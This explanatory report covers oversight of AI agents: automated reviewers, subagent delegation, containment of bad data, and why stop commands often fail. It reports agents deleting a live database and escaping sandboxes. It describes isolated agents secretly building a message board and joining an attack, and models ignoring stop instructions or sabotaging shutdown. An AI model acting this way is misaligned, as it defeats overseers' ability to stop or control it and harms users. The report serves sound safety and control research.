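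Watching a run live may be a good compromise if the agent is slow enough for the user to follow. A user who spends ten seconds reviewing each call will fall behind a fast run. The user also has to understand a problem, not just see it. Automated review can keep up and doesn't get tired. In a run of several hours, it may be the only form of oversight that covers every step in time, though its value depends on how often it is right.

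### When there is no time to step in

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, give an idea of how human supervision fails. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases and labelled each with one or more of 12 kinds of failure. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy because a person took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or observed.

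In one kind of failure, "no timely intervention", people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Of the 60 such incidents, 54 were at high autonomy. This failure occurred in 22% of all high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, hardly enough time for someone watching the screen to read the command.

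In another 38 incidents, users couldn't tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next. They were split evenly between low and high autonomy. One user asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

These counts cover only incidents that reached the databases, so they don't measure how often each failure happens, and the 22% doesn't estimate how often a supervisor would be too late. Cases where a supervisor stops an agent in time rarely make the news. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent than the others, so they involve different products, and many of the others concern a chatbot's answer, with no long sequence of actions to interrupt.

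The taxonomy also gives reasons not to rely on approval steps. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, an agent can skip the step, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, or the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, had an engineer's elevated access, so it avoided the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

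### A test of live intervention

Even a supervisor with enough time has to recognise when to intervene. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They recorded 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, and gave them to five models acting as supervisors.

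Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and the agent's next action. It could allow the action or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail. After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that point, carried out the replacement action and let the original agent continue. They did this five times for each intervention.

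As a control, they also repeated the agent's own action from the same point, since agents sometimes recover by luck. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The scores below are therefore percentage points above the control. The net score covers all 87 runs and deducts five points for every intervention.

| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net score |
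|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and raised the success rate, but by less than half. They were much better at recognizing that a run needed help than at choosing an action that would save it. Some failures also combined several mistakes, which one action couldn't fix.

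Canale and Soulis also gave four of these models the complete failed runs, told them the runs had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points this way, 14.5 more than it did as a live supervisor (p = 0.002). When supervising live, it often stepped in too early. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

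Choosing a supervisor by how well it explains failures afterwards, without testing it live, would be a mistake. But this is one simulation with few runs, and the supervised agents were small models making unintentional mistakes. It doesn't show how a supervisor would handle an agent that works around checks, as OpenAI's did. The supervisors were also models, so the numbers can't be applied to human supervisors.

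### The cost of false alarms

False alarms did almost no harm in this experiment, since the agent usually completed the task anyway. In real use, a false alarm at midnight may stop a run until someone wakes up. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. In *ReplayRCA*, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly stopped 4% of the good ones. If only one run in 100 went badly wrong, a supervisor with that error rate would raise about four false alarms for each real one, even if it caught every bad run. At GPT-6 Luna's rate of 32%, it would raise about 32. A user who has dismissed dozens of false alarms will probably dismiss the next alarm without reading it, as people do with permission prompts.

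A monitor can raise far fewer alerts than this. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, OpenAI checked tens of millions of trajectories of its internal coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one. But a monitor that raises few alerts may also be missing incidents. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show whether it caught the incidents that employees didn't notice.

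Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the trade-off. The automated check that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code has two stages. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, a quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through. At these rates, in a run of 2,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block 170, and the two together would block eight. Most of these blocks wouldn't interrupt anyone, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach.

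### Is an automated reviewer a reviewer?

One objection is that none of this is human oversight. If one model checks another, the user has delegated the supervision along with the work. The two models may also miss the same problems, especially if they come from the same company. When Anthropic described its check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was reviewing Claude's actions.

Anthropic's design addresses part of this problem. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. The reviewer doesn't see the results of the tool calls either, which protects it from instructions planted in a web page. Without those results, however, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a detail, such as the name of a file to delete, or invented it.

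The objection is strongest when the check has to judge what the user wanted. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could have quickly clarified this, but even a better model might have had to guess.

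However, people asked to approve commands manually often click without reading. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

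So an automated reviewer is a poor substitute for a careful person, but most people tire over several hundred calls, and it is a good substitute for a tired one. It makes sense to have software read every step and to ask the user only the few questions that depend on what they meant. OpenAI's monitor, for example, pauses a session and leaves the decision to the user. Claude Code asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if the run has no interface for asking.

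## Runs in which one agent directs others

Checking every step is easiest when a run has a single trajectory. Many runs now have several, because the agent that receives the request can start other agents to do parts of the work. Engineers call the first agent the orchestrator and the others subagents.

### How an orchestrator delegates

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to compare five packaging suppliers. The run could go as follows:

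1. The orchestrator splits the request into parts, in this case one per supplier.
2. It writes a prompt for each part and calls a tool that starts a subagent with that prompt.
3. The subagents work at the same time, each in its own loop and with its own context.
4. As each subagent finishes, the harness passes its final message to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator starts more subagents if something is missing. Otherwise it combines the reports into an answer.

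The owner wrote only the first prompt. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, a new subagent normally sees neither the orchestrator's conversation with the user nor the results of its tool calls. The orchestrator has to put everything the subagent needs into the subagent's prompt. If the owner asked for recycled cardboard and the orchestrator leaves that out, the subagents will compare the wrong products.

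Claude Code normally gives subagents the project's file of standing rules, so they receive those rules even if the orchestrator doesn't pass them on. The orchestrator can also start a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation.

A subagent returns only its final message to the orchestrator, which keeps the orchestrator's context small even when the subagent has read dozens of files. The orchestrator may shorten that message in its own answer, so the owner gets a summary of a summary. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, so anyone reviewing the whole run has to open each one.

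### From one prompt to 1,800 calls

Subagents can start other subagents, so, as Anthropic puts it, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents". If an orchestrator starts five subagents and each of them starts five more, the run has 30 subagents. If each makes 60 tool calls, the request leads to 1,800 calls, not counting the orchestrator's own.

At one call every five seconds, a single agent would need two and a half hours to make 1,800 calls. The 30 subagents could make them in about ten minutes, even if the second group waited for the first to finish. Delegation therefore makes it much harder to watch a run live.

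In general, if every agent starts b subagents and the tree has d levels below the orchestrator, there are b + b² + … + bᵈ subagents. A third level in the example would add 125 subagents and bring the total to 155, with 9,300 calls. Limiting depth is more effective than limiting how many agents run at once. The latter slows the growth but doesn't limit the total, because new agents can start as others finish.

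As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, gives a default depth of one level and a maximum of six agents open at once. The tree of 30 couldn't form under those settings. OpenAI warns that a greater depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out".

Anthropic's developer kit is more permissive. *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, a post by Kelly on a software vendor's blog, lists its defaults as a nesting depth of three, 20 subagents at once and no spending cap. Developers can tighten all three settings, and an example from Anthropic allows no nesting, five subagents at once and $5 of spending.

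### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the best-known early account of this design. It describes a lead agent that planned the research and saved the plan outside its context, because the harness would cut off the context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then started three to five subagents at once. After they returned their findings, it decided whether to investigate further. Finally, a separate agent added the citations.

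On Anthropic's internal test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

The multi-agent system typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Anthropic wrote that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It doesn't report how well one agent would have done with the same number of tokens, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from the division of labour. Extra tokens might have helped a single agent less, though, since they all have to pass through one context.

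Early versions of Anthropic's research system delegated badly. Some started 50 subagents for a simple query. When the lead agent gave the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both covered supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then told the lead agent to write more detailed prompts and to match the effort to the question, from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research. It also judged that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research did.

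### Hundreds of agents

Coding products adopted subagents anyway, and in March 2026 Willison wrote that they were widely supported in coding agents. That spring, Anthropic introduced "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts the agents and controls what runs next. Anthropic says a workflow can use dozens to hundreds of agents per run. Two summaries of its documentation, *Ingest* and one from Inventive HQ, give a limit of 1,000 agents per run, with up to 16 working at once. If each agent made 60 calls, a run with 1,000 agents would make 60,000 calls.

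Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that the first time a workflow triggers, the product shows the user what is about to run and asks for confirmation. This plan approval has the usual drawback that the user can't see the tool calls in advance, and there may be tens of thousands of them.

An agent may start subagents without being asked. Codex used to start them only on explicit request, but *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new "proactive" mode in which it can start them when they seem likely to help. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, so Claude Code's standard instructions are to delegate only when asked. Anthropic also advises developers to set hard limits, because an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

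### Atlassian's return to a single agent

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 it gave its assistant, Rovo, an orchestrator with a specialist subagent for each product. In 2026 it replaced them with one agent that calls all the tools directly.

Its main criticism was that a subagent saw only a summary of the task, and the orchestrator saw only a summary of the subagent's findings. Error messages and the tools' original output were lost. When a search failed, the orchestrator often had to ask again or guess why. In the new design, the model that makes a call also reads the result or error, so it can correct the call itself.

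On a set of hard questions that required several tools, the new version scored 77%, compared with 71% for the old version with updated models. The rate of fully completed Confluence tasks rose by 23% in relative terms. In live use, Atlassian's measure of user satisfaction rose by only 0.83%.

These results don't isolate the effect of removing the subagents, because Atlassian also raised the step limit from a handful to 150, doubled the time limit to 20 minutes and added prepared instructions for common tasks. Some of the gain probably came from letting the assistant work longer. The complaint about summaries is still plausible. It fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that most citation errors in one research system began with the agent that combined the other agents' work.

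Atlassian's new agent still delegates when a question divides into independent parts. To investigate checkout errors across incident reports, code changes and customer feedback, for example, it starts copies of itself. Each copy has the full set of tools and researches one part from beginning to end.

The two companies disagree less than they appear to. Subagents are useful when each can finish its part without knowing what the others have found, as when each looks up the board members of a different company. They are a poor choice when one step depends on the details of another. A single agent is also easier to supervise, because its errors and tool results are all in one trajectory.

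### What happens to the user's permissions

When an orchestrator delegates work, it also passes on some of its access to files, accounts and services. Security researchers generally want each agent to pass on no more than it has:

permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same rule to budgets and expiry dates, and adds that the subagents' budgets together must not exceed what the parent has left. Otherwise, a parent with $10 could start five subagents with $10 each, and they could spend $50 in total. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes ceilings on other quantities, including the number of irreversible effects. The software sets these ceilings at the start, and no agent can raise them. A ceiling on irreversible effects would matter in a large tree of agents, where even rare irreversible calls add up.

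The rule prevents a subagent from gaining access that the orchestrator never had. But it allows a subagent to have exactly the same permissions as the orchestrator, and products often work that way. If a developer doesn't list a subagent's tools, Anthropic gives it every tool available to subagents. OpenAI says that if a user changes the approval settings during a session, for example by switching approvals off, Codex applies the change to new subagents too, even if their own configuration is different.

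Even strictly narrowing permissions doesn't preserve what the user meant. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to find customers who paid too much tax and prepare apologies, but to send nothing until a lawyer has read the text. The orchestrator, which has permission to send email, tells a subagent to "write to these 40 customers and apologise". The subagent never sees the instruction about the lawyer and sends 40 emails, without any agent exceeding its permissions.

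*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the transitive delegation problem, in which some of the context may be lost each time one agent hands work to another. The last agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can verify the credential, but it can't check whether the action still relates to what the user authorized.

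*DelegateGuard* (2026) tries to preserve some of the intent by giving each set of permissions a purpose, which an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes permissions to a subagent. In its example, an orchestrator whose purpose is to summarise a confidential contract can start a subagent to format the summary and return it to the user. If the orchestrator also tries to let the subagent send the summary to an outside web address, the software refuses before the subagent starts.

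For the apologies, this would help only if the recorded purpose distinguished drafting from sending. If the software had recorded the purpose as "apologise for tax error", sending all 40 emails would fit it. The condition about the lawyer could get lost when the owner's sentences are turned into a purpose. The simplest protection is to withhold the run's permission to send email until the lawyer has finished.

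*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents recheck their authority before every privileged action and never treat another agent's message as proof of permission. It also warns that subagents may keep running after someone ends the agent that started them. Rechecking authority is sensible, but a subagent can check it against the owner's words only if it has the original request as well as the orchestrator's prompt.

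### Data moves between branches

Permission rules follow the tree of agents from parent to child, but data can move between any two agents that share a folder or memory. Suppose one subagent saves prices in a shared file, and a subagent in another branch reads the file and orders stock. A wrong price would then lead to a wrong order, even though the first subagent had no permission to buy anything, the second stayed within its permissions, and neither instructed the other.

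*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case with far more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents used their shared login to a software repository to build a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A diagram of which agent had started which would not have shown this communication between agents.

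### The Airlock experiments

*AIRLOCK*, a preprint from November 2026, tests how to respond when someone discovers that an agent has produced bad data. Zhan and colleagues first set up a small smart-home service. A planner supplies the device schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp. A third agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

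The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, in the median run, 15 of the 81 tasks had already used the bad data and seven wrong lamp commands had taken effect. Another 13 could still be stopped, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later.

The table gives averages over five runs for each response to the alert.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Replies affected by the bad schedule | Commands from the unaffected agent |
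|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the faulty output achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Cancelling actions that were waiting to run would hardly have helped either, because agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions across this service and seven other workflows when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started. Blocking every device command protected the lamp, but it also stopped the agent that had done nothing wrong.

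Airlock records which agent has read what. After an alert, it uses this record to trace where the bad data has spread. Full quarantine, the default, pauses every agent the data has reached and holds back their actions. The optimized cut instead looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates the bad data from the actions that need protection, considering only restrictions that can take effect in time. In the smart home, the optimized cut withdrew the assistant's permission to use the lamp but let the assistant keep answering questions.

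That is only partly good, because the assistant's memory already contained the bad schedule, which affected every reply. The zeros for replies in the table mean the assistant wasn't answering, so they aren't a success either. The results also depended on when the alert came. When it came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the output kept all 45 replies correct, while both versions of Airlock averaged nine.

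A second experiment used language models and real lamps. A tree of agents used a shared calendar, in which the researchers had corrupted a booking, to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. The models that read the bad entry accepted it every time. In 20 runs without containment, using Gemma 4 and several commercial models, 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements took effect after the alert, compared with none when Airlock was used. When the bad entry reached the planner at the top of the tree, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the optimized cut allowed five correct answers.

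With existing controls, preventing all later harm from a faulty agent usually means losing sound work. Zhan and colleagues ran other workflows on A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all later harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the sound work that was at risk. Both versions of Airlock also prevented it in all 42. In the median run, one version kept 83% of the sound work at risk and the other kept 100%. The researchers also reviewed seven agent frameworks and protocols, and none had a control for finding the agents that had used a bad output.

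### What Airlock needs in order to work

In the main experiments, the alert correctly named the source of the fault, and finding that source is often the hard part in practice. In another 36 runs, the alert reported only a symptom further along. Airlock ranked the true source second in all of them, behind the symptom. When it started from the symptom, it missed harm in other branches that had received data from the same source. The optimized cut then prevented all later harm in 9 of 12 runs.

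Zhan and colleagues also assume that every message and action passes through Airlock's software, and that agents may malfunction but don't try to evade it. OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, would have violated the second assumption. Airlock can't reverse effects that occurred before it acted.

The record shows which agents have seen bad data, but not whether it influenced them. In a trial with three commercial coding agents, outdated text reached a reviewer three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as affected. An agent that reads a bad file to repair it also counts as affected. In a long run, this could lead Airlock to restrict a lot of sound work.

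The preprint gives two conflicting ranges for the typical delay in collecting records in a test with 16 sites, 27 to 35 seconds and 42 to 72 seconds. Either delay is too long to stop a lamp command due in eight seconds. That test was part of a trial with 63 agents, in which the central record fell so far behind that Airlock prevented all later harm in only one of 22 runs. The researchers say their prototype is limited to roughly ten agents on three machines, so it couldn't yet contain a fault in a workflow with hundreds of agents.

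## What a stop command halts

A stop command normally prevents a run from taking further steps. An action in flight, which the harness has sent but hasn't yet received a result for, may still go through. Stopping the run doesn't undo committed effects, which are changes already made in outside systems, such as an email the agent has sent.

A stop command passes through several layers of software between the button and the outside world. A cooperative stop works only if the model, tool or remote service receives the command and acts on it. A forced stop comes from outside the model, such as when the harness ends the loop, the operating system kills a process or someone revokes the agent's credentials.

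### Two hundred emails

Suppose an agent is emailing 200 customers of an online shop about new prices, with a separate tool call for each email. The owner notices a wrong price and presses stop. When the harness acts on the stop command, the mail service has confirmed 120 emails, five calls are still awaiting a response, and the harness has not yet made the other 75.

The 75 messages stay unsent, and nobody can recall the 120 already sent. Some or all of the other five may have reached the mail service. Between 120 and 125 customers will therefore receive the wrong price, assuming the service delivers everything it accepts.

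The harness may have no record of which customers those are. One request may have been lost on its way to the mail service, while another may have arrived but its confirmation was still on the way back when the harness stopped listening. In both cases, the harness received no response. Each of the five emails may or may not have been sent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists of recipients.

The owner now wants to send a correction only to the people who got the wrong price. Writing to 120 people could miss up to five who need the correction, while writing to 125 could confuse up to five who never got the first email. Either mistake is minor with a price list, but if the agent had been paying suppliers, the owner would have to check five payments with the bank before trying again.

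The number of actions in flight is roughly the rate at which the agent sends them multiplied by the time each takes to confirm. An agent that sends ten emails a second, each taking half a second to confirm, has about five in flight. Any delay in the stop signal adds to the damage. If the signal takes three seconds to reach the harness, the agent sends another 30 emails. With that delay, the owner in this example would have pressed the button when only 95 emails had gone out.

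### Pause, redirect, cancel, kill and revoke

People use the word "stop" for several different commands.

| Command | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the next step so that the run can resume later | The harness holding back every branch of the run |
| Redirect | Replaces the current work with new instructions | The old work ending before it does more |
| Cancel | Ends the run with nothing to replace it | Each layer passing on the signal |
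| Kill | Ends a process at once | Finding every process |
| Revoke credentials | Makes outside services refuse later requests | The service checking the credential before it acts |

Closing a window does not stop a background response. The response continues without the connection, and the client can reconnect to it, according to the sample code in OpenAI's *Background mode*. In Genkit, Google's toolkit for building AI applications, a program can limit how long it waits for a background task, but reaching that limit does not stop the task. In sample code for its Agents API, OpenAI treats a stream of updates that closes early as an error and tells the developer to retrieve the saved state, since the run may still be going.

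Pausing matters most for oversight, because an approval prompt works by pausing the run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how much a pause stops in six agent frameworks, the ready-made harness software that many developers build on. Suppose an agent requests a refund, which needs approval, and in the same step requests an email telling the customer that the refund is coming. The framework pauses for approval of the refund but still sends the email, so the customer is promised a refund even if it is then rejected.

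Khan found this flaw in all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, including the widely used open-source LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, allows review only after a tool has run. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions due in the same step as the pause went ahead. The 331 parallel actions due in later steps did not run, nor did the 363 that depended on the approval.

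LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which most users would probably take to mean the whole run. Khan concedes that the frameworks imply a complete pause without formally promising one, and a developer could argue that only the refund needed approval, so the email could be sent without it. Live models triggered the flaw in 215 of 1,200 runs, but it may seldom matter in everyday use. In a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the models made changes one at a time, so there was no second action to run while the first awaited approval.

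According to its documentation, LangGraph resumes a stopped run by restarting the interrupted step from the beginning, so an email sent earlier in that step goes out twice. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it.

Redirecting an agent combines a new instruction with a cancellation. In the open-source framework Eino, the new message enters a queue, the framework cancels the current agent at the next safe point, and a new turn starts with everything in the queue, according to CloudWeGo's guide *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*. If the shop owner types "leave out the last price", the agent can keep sending the old text until it reaches that safe point.

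Killing a process works even if it doesn't respond to a stop command, but may erase the only record of which emails were still being sent. Revoking the agent's mail credentials works even if the owner can't find the process. It doesn't recall emails that the mail service has already accepted, and some services keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires. Revocation also cuts off anything else that uses the same credential, perhaps including the shop's order confirmations.

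### The interface and the model

A stop button sends a message but does not itself halt the task. In Genkit, an abort command changes the saved status of a background task from "pending" to "aborting". The worker, the program that carries out the task, then has to detect the change, stop, and set the status to "aborted". The stop is cooperative, meaning that it depends on the worker, which is ordinary software written to respond to the command. The "aborting" status is useful because it lets the user see that the task may still be doing something. An interface that displayed "stopped" as soon as the user pressed the button would often be wrong for a few seconds.

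Even a final status such as "cancelled" may later change. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, described a background request to GPT-4.1 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Jha cancelled it within a second, and its status changed to "cancelled". A few minutes later the status was "completed", and the full answer was available. This is one user's report about an older model. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation is "best effort", but that isn't an official Microsoft statement.

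The moderator advised developers to keep their own record of cancelled jobs and discard any results that arrive later. That seems wise even if the problem is rare, because a program waiting for the word "completed" could otherwise act on a cancelled job's result.

According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Cancel a response*, the cancel command works only on background responses. The sample reply has the status "cancelled". That status describes the model's response and doesn't mean that any changes made since the request have been undone.

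At the level of the model, the stop is forced, since the server can end the computation without the model's involvement, but it isn't instantaneous. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this at Nvidia with vLLM, a common program for running language models. Aborting a request removes its future work from the schedule but doesn't withdraw work the server has already given to a processor, or text that is waiting for a slow reader.

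Across 18 trials, readers received 170 tokens, or about nine per trial, from requests that a newer request had already replaced. In another test, the replacement waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a point where it could switch.

Nine extra tokens on a screen do no harm, but a tool call also begins as text, and the late tokens might complete one, so the harness has to discard any tool call that arrives after the stop. Zhang and colleagues built a system that does something similar inside the server. It labels all output with a version number and withholds output from any version the user has replaced, even while the processor is still finishing it. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no obsolete output got through.

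### The harness loop and its tools

Ending the loop is the most dependable part of a stop, because the harness doesn't call the model again and the model can't prevent this. The model can then request no more tool calls in that loop, but a tool that is already running may continue.

Khan tested this with small programs that run without a model. Each program starts a tool that writes a line to a log at the point where a real tool would have its effect, such as sending an email. Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working and checked whether the line appeared after the framework had reported the cancellation.

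Whether a tool stopped after the cancellation depended on how it was written, which the user can't see. In all five Python frameworks, a tool that ran on a separate thread finished its work anyway. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside others, and Python has no supported way to end one from outside. In LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, the same tool stopped in time if the developer had written it as asynchronous code, which regularly returns control to the framework. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even the asynchronous tool finished its work.

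So two products with identical stop buttons can respond differently when the button is pressed. Khan considers this less serious than the flaw in pauses because it affects only one action. That is true when each email is a separate call, but coding agents often write a script and run it with one command. If the shop's agent had done this, the harness would have had only one call running, and the script could have gone on to email all 200 customers.

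A developer can run such a script as a separate process, which the operating system can kill. Some frameworks use this kind of forced stop. Zhan and colleagues, who developed Airlock, report that Microsoft's older framework AutoGen kills the processes that execute code but lets ordinary synchronous tools finish.

A forced stop at an arbitrary moment may leave a file half written, or an order marked as paid with no payment recorded, so for some tools a short wait would be better. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets developers cancel a streamed run either immediately or after the current turn. Waiting for the turn to end gives tools time to finish cleanly, but they can also take further actions in that time, such as sending more emails.

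Time limits have the same weakness as stop buttons. In LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, Khan found that a tool could still take effect after the program reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished, so the limit didn't stop any of it. OpenAI's Agents SDK handled the problem best because it rejects a time limit on a synchronous tool, so the developer learns during construction that the limit wouldn't work.

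Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that people often recommend for agents. Temporal delivers a cancellation only when a task sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. A task that sent heartbeats stopped before it had any effect, but one that sent none still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal documents this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

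These tests show that late effects can happen, but not how often. Khan designed each program to produce one particular failure, although 13 public incident reports support the findings on cancellation and repeated actions. As a fix, Khan offers a small program outside the framework that every effect must pass through and that blocks any effect from a cancelled run.

### Subagents and remote services

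A stop signal also has to reach any agents the orchestrator has started. In Eino, a redirect that waits for a safe point doesn't automatically extend to nested subagents. A developer can add a time limit, such as five seconds, after which the framework cancels immediately and ends the subagents as well. It is sensible to try a cooperative stop first and force one if that fails. Without the time limit or an explicit setting, the user could redirect the orchestrator while its subagents continued the old work.

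Zhan and colleagues found a related gap in Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft framework, where agents that have already received a message continue after someone cancels the group. OpenAI's sample code for the Agents API follows the main agent's turn and keeps reading after a subagent's turn ends. To confirm that every subagent has finished, a developer has to check separately for the events that end their turns.

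At the last layer, another company usually runs the software. The harness can send a cancellation request to a mail service or another firm's agent, but can't enforce it. Unless the user revokes the credentials, stopping depends on the other system complying, and even after revocation that system may complete requests it has already accepted.

The table compares five common systems. The details for the last four come from Zhan and colleagues' review of official documentation and released software.

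| System | What the operator can cancel | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI background mode | A background response, by its identifier | Continues if the connection merely drops |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, at once or after the turn | Asynchronous tools stop at the next opportunity, synchronous tools don't stop |
| LangGraph | One run or several | The worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
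| Agent2Agent (A2A) | One task at a time | The agent attempts to cancel, without a guarantee of success |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |

Khan tested an earlier release of the Agents SDK and found the same difference between the two kinds of tool, which supports the entry for the SDK.

Under MCP, a server that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A stricter rule might not achieve much, because the work may have finished before the signal arrived, and a protocol can't undo an email that has been sent. It would help more if every cancellation returned an account of what had happened. For the price emails, the account would list 120 as sent, 75 as not sent and five as unknown, so the owner would know which five to check.

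A2A has no command that cancels all tasks, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually. For a run with 30 subagents on several servers, that could take longer than the remaining work. In the earlier Airlock experiments, cancelling only the faulty agent often failed to prevent later harm because other agents had already used its output.

### Telling the agent to stop

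A person can also write "stop" to the agent and rely on the model to comply, which is a purely cooperative stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how well this works.

In the main experiment, an agent logged in to a server and checked its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the agent's first or second command, a notice told any AI agent to run no more commands and to report what it had done. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

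GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the stop notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. Their final reports, which they wrote after finishing the work, always mentioned the notice if it had appeared in the conversation but never if it had appeared in the command output.

Ignoring a notice in command output is partly defensible, because an attacker can plant text there, and an agent that halted on any such notice would be easy to disable. This doesn't explain the trials in which the notice came through the conversation. Munirathinam compares the result with a 2025 finding by Schlatter and colleagues that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

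The same agents complied more often when they had not yet started the task. In a separate experiment, the server displayed a banner instructing AI agents to withdraw. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. Agents may be more likely to decline a task than to leave one unfinished, but the two notices also differed in wording and placement.

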